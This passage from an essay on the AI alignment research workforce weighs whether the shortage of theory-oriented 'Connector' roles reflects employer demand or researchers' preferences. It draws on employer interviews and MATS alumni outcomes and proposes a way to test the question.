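Employers had many more aspiring Connectors than they could use. This is the best available evidence for separating what people want to do from what someone will pay them to do, and it suggests that preferences alone did not produce the field's bias towards experiments. The evidence is imperfect because it comes from interviewers' impressions, and because many of those applicants also wanted to run experiments.

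Employers may have turned Connectors away because the applicants lacked good ideas, rather than because employers disliked their style of research. One interviewee said a new Connector's ideas "would have to be *really good*", because the field already had many people with bad ones. Most organisations would also have made an exception for someone with a strong record, which suggests they saw inexperienced Connectors as a risk. A beginner can reduce that risk only by producing good work, and an Iterator can usually do this sooner and with more help.

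Alumni figures are weaker evidence of preferences. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, which could mean proving theorems or testing products. About a tenth of alumni had co-founded organisations by 2026, including Timaeus, which later became part of Resolution, and Simplex, which develops a mathematical theory of what neural networks represent. Some people who wanted to do theory therefore created jobs that employers had not offered, although they first had to find funding.

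MATS could test the question more directly by comparing the tracks applicants choose, before they know which mentors will take them, with the work they are doing three years later. If applicants who chose theory had moved to experiments much more often than those who chose experiments had moved to theory, opportunity would be a likely reason, though some would have changed their minds for good scientific reasons. Even the first choice does not reflect preference alone, because applicants can already see which fellowships pay more and lead to jobs.
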